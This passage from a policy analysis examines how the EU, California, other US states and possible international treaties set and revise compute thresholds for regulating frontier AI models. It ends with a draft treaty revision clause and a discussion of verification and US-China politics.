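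The Commission's power to change the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024, then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects by about the end of April 2029. Either body can revoke the power at any time, but revocation does not undo earlier acts (European Union). If the Commission raised the threshold to 5 × 10^25 and Parliament then revoked the power, the new threshold would stay in force until legislators amended the Act.

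A delegated act can change only non-essential parts of a law, so the Commission probably could not use one to add a revenue test like California's. That would make it much easier for the Commission to offer a different compute threshold in negotiations than to offer an exemption for small companies.

The Commission can change which models are above the threshold more quickly by revising how compute is counted. Most of the counting rule is in its guidelines, which it can revise without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object. For example, if it stopped counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data, a model with a total of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, 2 × 10^24 of it from generating such data, would drop below the threshold.

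### Advice from the Joint Research Centre and the scientific panel

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, has worked on the AI Act since 2020. From September 2024 to June 2025, it and the AI Office ran a pool of 15 outside experts. The experts produced six studies, which the JRC released in October 2025 (Joint Research Centre, 2025).

Erben, Negele, Heim and one co-author (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the compute threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They advise using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue against using it to track a fixed level of ability, because better algorithms keep changing how much compute that ability takes. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. The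 study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

This advice is hard to turn into a number. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gave compute figures for 25 models. Of these, 16 were at or above 2 × 10^25 and six at or above 5 × 10^25, so a target of 10 to 20 models would have put the threshold between those values. But CSIS, also using Epoch's data, counted only about 18 models above 10^25 in May 2026, which would be a reason to leave the threshold unchanged. The Commission should be able to count more accurately than either, because providers have to send it their own estimates.

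The Commission was late to appoint the scientific panel. It advertised for members in June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and appointed 60 a year later (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The members, who include Yoshua Bengio, serve renewable two-year terms, and their combined expertise includes compute measurement.

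The panel advises on how to classify models and can also influence a revision of the threshold through its alerts, although Article 51(3) doesn't require the Commission to consult it before changing the number. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can alert the AI Office to a model that it suspects meets the conditions for systemic risk. Several alerts about models below 10^25 would be good evidence against raising the threshold. The panel held a special meeting in October 2026 on loss of control, the monitoring of models, and AI systems that improve themselves, but not on the threshold (European Commission).

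### The EU review since 2025

By July 2025 the Commission had a plan to update the threshold and intended to brief member states on 18 September. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies. Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, though not necessarily a higher number, along with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets providers contest the presumption, so the experts presumably wanted a stronger or clearer procedure.

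The Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from the plans to simplify EU digital law that it proposed on 19 November 2025. The AI part of those plans became the Digital Omnibus. In February 2026, the threshold review was on the Commission's internal list of priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on MLex's account of the document. The Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, but it was unclear whether that meant postponing them beyond 2026.

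Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission hadn't committed to a new threshold, even though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. He describes the issue as an early test of whether the EU can adapt its rules without making them unpredictable.

The Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, did not change Article 51. It amended Article 97 only to add powers on other subjects, and kept the Commission's power over the threshold on the same terms. The threshold in the Commission's consolidated text was still 10^25 on 23 November, and no draft delegated act appears to be public.

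Parliament adopted the Omnibus on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. EU legislators therefore made more than 40 amendments to the Act in just over eight months. The Commission would need about as long to change the threshold alone, so procedure doesn't explain the delay in updating it. Legislators had a strong reason to hurry with the Omnibus because the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but there is no such deadline for changing the threshold.

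If the Commission published a draft in mid-January 2027, a new threshold could take effect between about the end of June and mid-November. A provider that starts a training run before then should plan for the existing 10^25 threshold.

### California's yearly recommendations

An earlier version of SB 53 was closer to the EU procedure because it would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to "address opposition concerns", according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025.

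Instead, the state's Department of Technology must advise legislators each year on whether and how to change the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The November 2026 report on AI safety, from the agency that oversees the department, is separate.

SB 53 directs the department to consider similar thresholds in federal rules and international standards, and to consult academics, companies and the open-source community. The department must also consider whether a developer can tell before training that it will be covered, which favours a compute threshold over a capability threshold.

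The department can't change the definitions itself, and legislators don't have to act on its advice. If it recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027, legislators could introduce a bill in the following weeks and pass it by mid-September. The governor would have until about mid-October to sign the bill, which would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

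### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois also set their thresholds at 10^26 in statute. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, so it may settle questions the legislature left open, such as whether generating synthetic data counts. But an agency can't normally replace a number in a statute unless legislators have clearly given it that power. A developer that hears of a planned change in either state should therefore check whether it is an agency rule or a bill.

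State legislators can move quickly when they agree. New York's amending bill, which replaced the RAISE Act's definition of a large developer, became law on 27 March 2026, 80 days after it was introduced. The EU's objection period alone is longer, at three months. But the governor and legislators had negotiated the main changes beforehand, and a disputed bill could take a year or fail.

Illinois has less flexibility late in the year because a bill its legislators pass after 31 May needs a three-fifths majority in each chamber to take effect before the following June. California's yearly recommendations don't bind the other two states, so keeping the three thresholds equal would take three separate bills.

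### Speed, expertise, certainty and lobbying

The EU and California differ most in who can make a change and how much else they can change at the same time.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Legislature and governor |
| Regular review | None required by Article 51(3) | Recommendations every year |
| Time from a published draft or recommendation | Five and a half to ten months | About a year |
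| Technical advice | JRC studies and a 60-member panel | Department of Technology, after outside consultation |
| What else can change with the number | Benchmarks and indicators | Any part of the law |

The EU has much more technical expertise than California. California's Department of Technology mainly approves and oversees the state's own IT projects, so it will have to rely heavily on outsiders to judge what a training run of 10^26 operations can produce. But the department has an annual deadline, so it must say publicly every year whether the threshold should change, whereas the Commission can let a review continue indefinitely.

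California's procedure gives developers more certainty in the short term. A company that starts a training run in early 2027 can be fairly confident that California will still use 10^26 when the run ends that summer, because an ordinary bill passed in 2027 wouldn't take effect until January 2028. In the EU, the threshold could change during the run. If it rose from 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 while a developer was training a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the presumption would probably no longer apply, and the developer might already have paid for evaluations it no longer needed.

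A lower threshold would cause a different problem in California, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. If legislators replaced 10^26 with 10^25, a company that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in 2025 would become a frontier developer even if it had since stopped training large models. It wouldn't have to publish a transparency report until it released a new or substantially modified frontier model, but it would have to report critical safety incidents involving the old model. Legislators could avoid this by exempting models trained before the change.

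Both procedures are open to lobbying. In the EU, much of it comes from governments, including those of France and Germany, which were pursuing the interests of their own companies. Industry groups also lobby over the guidelines. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now but calls for an optional alternative based on capabilities. A company with an efficient but highly capable model would have little reason to choose that alternative.

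In California, a bill to change the compute threshold gives lobbyists a chance to reopen the rest of the law. When legislators narrowed SB 53 in response to its opponents, they also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill. A legislator who wanted to lower the 10^26 threshold would have to consider which other provisions might be lost in exchange. The European Commission avoids that risk by changing its threshold through a delegated act, though officials may face more pressure over the threshold itself because there is little else to bargain over.

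### How two equal thresholds would drift apart

Suppose that on 1 January 2028 the EU and California both have a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and use the same counting rule. Both want to cover only the most advanced models and agree that the threshold should roughly triple each year. That is slower than the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute that Epoch AI has measured.

Suppose the Commission adopts a delegated act in early September 2028 that changes the EU's compute threshold. Neither Parliament nor the Council objects, and the new threshold takes effect on 15 December. California's Department of Technology recommends the same threshold on 1 January 2029, and legislators pass a bill that takes effect a year later. By then the Commission has changed the EU threshold again, after Parliament and the Council let its power to adopt delegated acts renew in 2029.

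| Date | EU threshold | California threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | 10^26 | 10^26 | None |
| 15 December 2028 | 3 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Threefold |
| 15 December 2029 | 10^27 | 10^26 | Tenfold |
| 1 January 2030 | 10^27 | 3 × 10^26 | About threefold |

After less than two years, the two thresholds would again differ by a factor of ten, but with the EU's higher instead of California's. A developer that released a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2029 would have to publish a transparency report in California, while the EU would no longer presume that the model posed systemic risk. If California's governor vetoed the bill, the tenfold difference would last for at least another year, unless the Commission widened it by raising the EU threshold again.

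The governments in this example disagree only about timing. If California wanted to keep covering models as capable as those trained with 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2028, and the compute needed for a given ability halved every nine months, its department would recommend lowering the threshold to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 January 2029. If legislators adopted that recommendation, the EU's threshold would be 25 times California's when the change took effect in January 2030.

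## Writing and revising a shared threshold in an international agreement

The two thresholds in that example diverge because each government changes its number by its own procedure. An international agreement could prevent this by setting one number and one procedure for changing it. Several groups have proposed agreements with compute thresholds, but most of their numbers are limits on training, so they are a poor guide to where to set a reporting threshold.

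### The numbers in treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten found compute thresholds in four of the eight proposals they surveyed. The most detailed is the complete draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The others are Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others.

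| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The second row is open to question because Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as an initial ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing it triggers more scrutiny, which isn't a ban. But Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so he presumably knows what they meant.

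The bans differ mainly in how much danger their designers expect from models like today's. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. They therefore set their limit slightly below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025. By their count, 50 to 100 existing models were already above 10^24 FLOP. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed every model with a compute figure on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.

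A fixed compute limit also becomes looser as algorithms improve. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a global cap of 10^24 FLOP two years before the draft treaty did. Scher and colleagues use the estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in late 2025 would be about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2023. For this reason, their treaty would also restrict research on algorithms.

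The lower thresholds in these proposals also trigger much stricter requirements than current laws do. Above 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty would require a developer to submit all its training code and data, then wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The EU asks developers to notify it by e-mail at 10^25 FLOP. The 10^22 figure is a weak precedent for a reporting threshold because it was chosen for a licensing system.

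The counting rules differ too. *Keep the Future Human* counts the teacher's training compute toward a distilled model's total, so the earlier student trained on text from Llama 3.1 405B would have to be registered, although its total under the EU's rules is well below 10^25 FLOP.

The proposals also differ on the direction of future changes. Belfield expects a threshold for extra scrutiny to rise, so that it still covers only a few frontier models. Scher and colleagues want to be able to lower theirs if algorithms improve. An agreement has to settle which direction is intended before anyone can judge whether a revision is correct.

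### How three existing treaties change their numbers

Most treaty amendments bind only the countries that ratify them, which can take years. Three agreements have faster procedures for technical changes.

| Agreement | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can opt out | Shortest time from proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, adjustments | Any party | Consensus, or two-thirds of those voting, with majorities of both developed and developing countries | Nobody | About a year |
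| International Maritime Organization, ship safety rules | Any party | Two-thirds of those voting, then no objection from more than a third of parties or from half the world's fleet | Any party that objects in time | About two years |
| CITES, Appendices I and II | Any party | Two-thirds of those voting | Any party, within 90 days | About eight months |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limit for a listed chemical by "adjustment", which binds every party without ratification. The original text would have halved the use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. But adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment. The parties adopted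 one in 2016 to cover the refrigerants called HFCs, and the US Senate took nearly six years to approve it. A compute agreement would have the same problem if governments could change the 10^25 threshold by adjustment but needed an amendment to replace it with a capability test.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency for shipping. Under its older procedure, an amendment to the ship safety convention took effect only after two-thirds of parties had accepted it, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that level of acceptance. The 1974 convention introduced tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as agreement. Governments normally have two years to object, though they can shorten this to one year, and the change takes effect six months later.

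CITES regulates trade in endangered species by listing them in appendices. Governments judge proposals against published biological criteria, then vote at a conference held every two or three years. A country that enters a reservation on a species is treated as a non-party for trade in it. Japan, Norway and Iceland have entered reservations for whales.

Tacit acceptance is the most useful idea for a compute threshold, because governments can't block a change just by being slow to respond. But the IMO's two-year period is too long. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall ninefold before the new threshold applied. The Montreal Protocol's procedure is faster, but few governments would let others lower their compute threshold without a right to opt out.

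### A draft revision clause

The following clause sets a reporting threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP. Its dates and voting rules are only a starting point for negotiators.

1. **Annex.** The number and the counting rule are in an annex that the parties can revise. The duty itself, a short confidential report before training, is in the main text and changes only by ratified amendment.
2. **Technical body.** Fifteen experts, chosen by the parties, receive the compute totals from all reports and commission tests from national institutes.
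3. **Review date.** On 1 March each year, the body recommends a number for the following 1 January, even if it recommends no change.
4. **Criteria.** The body publishes the least compute with which any tested model reached an agreed reference score, the number of models that each possible threshold would cover, and the parties' chances of detecting an undeclared run of that size.
5. **Default.** The recommendation takes effect unless more than a third of parties object by 1 June. If they do, the old number stays for another year. A change of more than threefold needs a two-thirds vote in favour.
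6. **Opt-out.** A party that objects can keep the old number until the next review. If the United States or China does so, the other may too.
7. **Emergency.** If institutes in two countries confirm that the compute needed for the reference score has fallen at least threefold since the last review, the body can set a temporary threshold on 14 days' notice. It lapses after 120 days unless two-thirds of parties confirm it.

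The criteria use an idea from Al Ramiah and colleagues, who would adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. They doubt that capability tests reveal every danger, but consider them good enough to calibrate the threshold. The second criterion is needed because the first could lower the threshold from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 in three years, and regulators might then receive more reports than they could read. The parties should decide at the start which criterion has priority.

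The emergency route resembles one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in which the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days. To last longer, the change would need approval from an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. Thirty days is very little time for two governments that have to consult their agencies and companies.

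China would probably not accept weighting objections by computing power, as the IMO weights them by shipping tonnage. According to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, China has 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, less than 6%. The paired opt-out in point 6 gives both countries the same protection, but it also lets either one weaken the agreement.

Each party would also have to tie its own law to the annex, or the EU and California thresholds would diverge again. Congress has made this kind of link before, when it instructed the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up domestic phase-outs whenever the parties to the Montreal Protocol did so. California's legislature would have to agree to follow the annex.

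### The clause applied to a sevenfold efficiency gain

Suppose the agreement is in force with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, its parties have given priority to the reference score, and a developer finds a much more efficient way to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, a single gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A gain of that size would lower the equivalent threshold from 10^25 to about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

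| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 April 2029 | The developer publishes the method |
| 25 May | Institutes in two countries confirm the gain in small training runs |
| 1 June | The technical body announces a temporary threshold of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 15 June | The temporary threshold takes effect |
| 13 October | It lapses unless two-thirds of parties have confirmed it |

The change takes 66 days. By the Montreal procedure it would have taken until about spring 2030, and by the IMO's until 2031.

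A company that starts a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP with the new method on 1 July has to report it. The report is justified because the model should be about as capable as one trained with 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP using the old method. A second company that uses the old method for a run of the same size must also report, although the new method has not made its model any more capable. Requiring this is reasonable if the company only has to file a short report, but would be hard to defend if the threshold triggered audits.

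The institutes might also be wrong, because they tested the method only in small runs and some gains change with scale. If the gain in a full-sized run turned out to be only threefold, the right threshold would be 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the body could correct it before the October vote. If the developer kept its method secret, the institutes would have nothing to test. The first sign of the method might then be a surprisingly capable model, and the emergency route would start months later.

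If two-thirds of parties confirm the new number but the United States opts out, an American company could train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to 3.6 × 10^25 under the old method, without reporting it at home. The EU could still require a report if the company sold the model there. China would also be free to return to 10^25, and then the new threshold would not apply in either of the two countries that matter most.

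### What verification would require

Lowering the threshold makes undeclared runs harder to find. The table extends the earlier estimates for 90-day runs on H100s to the temporary threshold.

| Threshold | Chips | Power | Can satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 33 MW | Probably, if nobody hides it |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 3 MW | Unreliable |
| 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 450 | 0.5 MW | Very unlikely |

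According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the cooling equipment of a data centre with around 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and an entire 100-chip facility fits inside a 12-metre container. Perhaps a million AI chips have no traceable owner, enough for some 300 clusters that could each reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Koopmanschap and Barten regard hidden facilities as the hardest part of verification, because inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about.

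Scher and colleagues would address this by requiring every cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen such chips would need about two years to reach the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP. The requirement might be justified for a ban intended to prevent human extinction, but it is excessive for a reporting rule, where the worst likely result of cheating is that a government learns about a model late.

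A reporting agreement could start with one counting rule, a national register of large clusters, audits of cloud providers' billing records, and a right to question another government about a suspicious site. Hardware that can prove how much compute a training run used could come later. Governments that wanted on-site inspections would have to decide who can stop one. In the draft treaty, a challenge inspection needs consensus on the executive council, so China and the United States could each block an inspection on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes against it.

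Nuclear arms control shows the risk of agreeing on a number before agreeing on how to measure it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic signals, and they argued for years about the method. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better verification. The negotiators had also reached an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year wouldn't count as violations. A compute agreement would need a similar allowance, because estimates of training compute can be 30% off.

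### The politics of late 2026

The United States and China have announced an official dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly the same except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

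US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. None of these accounts mentions a compute threshold. But a technical body choosing a reference score would need, among other things, agreement on how to test models.

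Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. If the leaders didn't put a general principle in writing, they are far from agreeing on a numerical compute threshold with a counting rule and inspections.

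Trump's position is unclear. According to VOA, he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. Yet Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both he and Xi want regulations. He may have meant that each country should regulate its own companies, which would be consistent with both remarks.

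The Trump administration would probably oppose a compute agreement that could bind the United States through its silence, as it opposed a carbon price for shipping. In October 2025 it threatened visa restrictions and port fees against governments that supported the carbon price, which would have come into force by tacit acceptance at the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Member states voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The administration's own arrangement for testing frontier models is voluntary and has no public threshold.

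Chip policy is another obstacle, because Belfield's plan offers access to advanced chips as the incentive for joining, while the United States is restricting China's access to them. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that reports on their training runs would help the United States decide what to restrict next.

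A binding agreement with a shared threshold is therefore very unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029. Advance notice of very large training runs is more realistic, and Scher and colleagues include it as an early stage toward their treaty. The 1988 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches is a good precedent. China has had a similar agreement with Russia since 2009. A notice that a run will exceed 10^26 FLOP would reveal little about how the model works, and either government could stop sending notices if the other did.

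Even this would involve an argument over the number. DeepSeek-R1 took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. American negotiators might want a threshold low enough to cover such a model, but that would also cover far more American companies and be much harder to verify.

### Whose consent matters most

The United States matters most because the companies behind the largest known models are American. The president would have to submit a formal treaty to the Senate, where it would need 67 votes if every senator voted. The 56 Democrats in the new Senate would therefore need at least 11 Republicans to join them. The president could sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but forcing companies to report would still require authority from an existing or new law.

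Without China's consent, an agreement could still standardise reports among the EU, the United States and their allies, which would help regulators and companies. But it could not credibly limit training, because American leaders would be unlikely to restrict their own companies while Chinese ones continued.

An agreement that tracked chips would also need Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make the chips, their memory or the machines that produce them. Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so it probably couldn't sign. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which international inspectors visit under an agreement that includes the United States.

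The EU can join a treaty, but the US Constitution forbids states from making one. California could still sign a non-binding understanding with the European Commission on a counting rule or a common form. It went further in 2014, when it linked its carbon market with Quebec's. The federal government sued, arguing that the state had in effect made a treaty, and a federal court rejected the claim in 2020.
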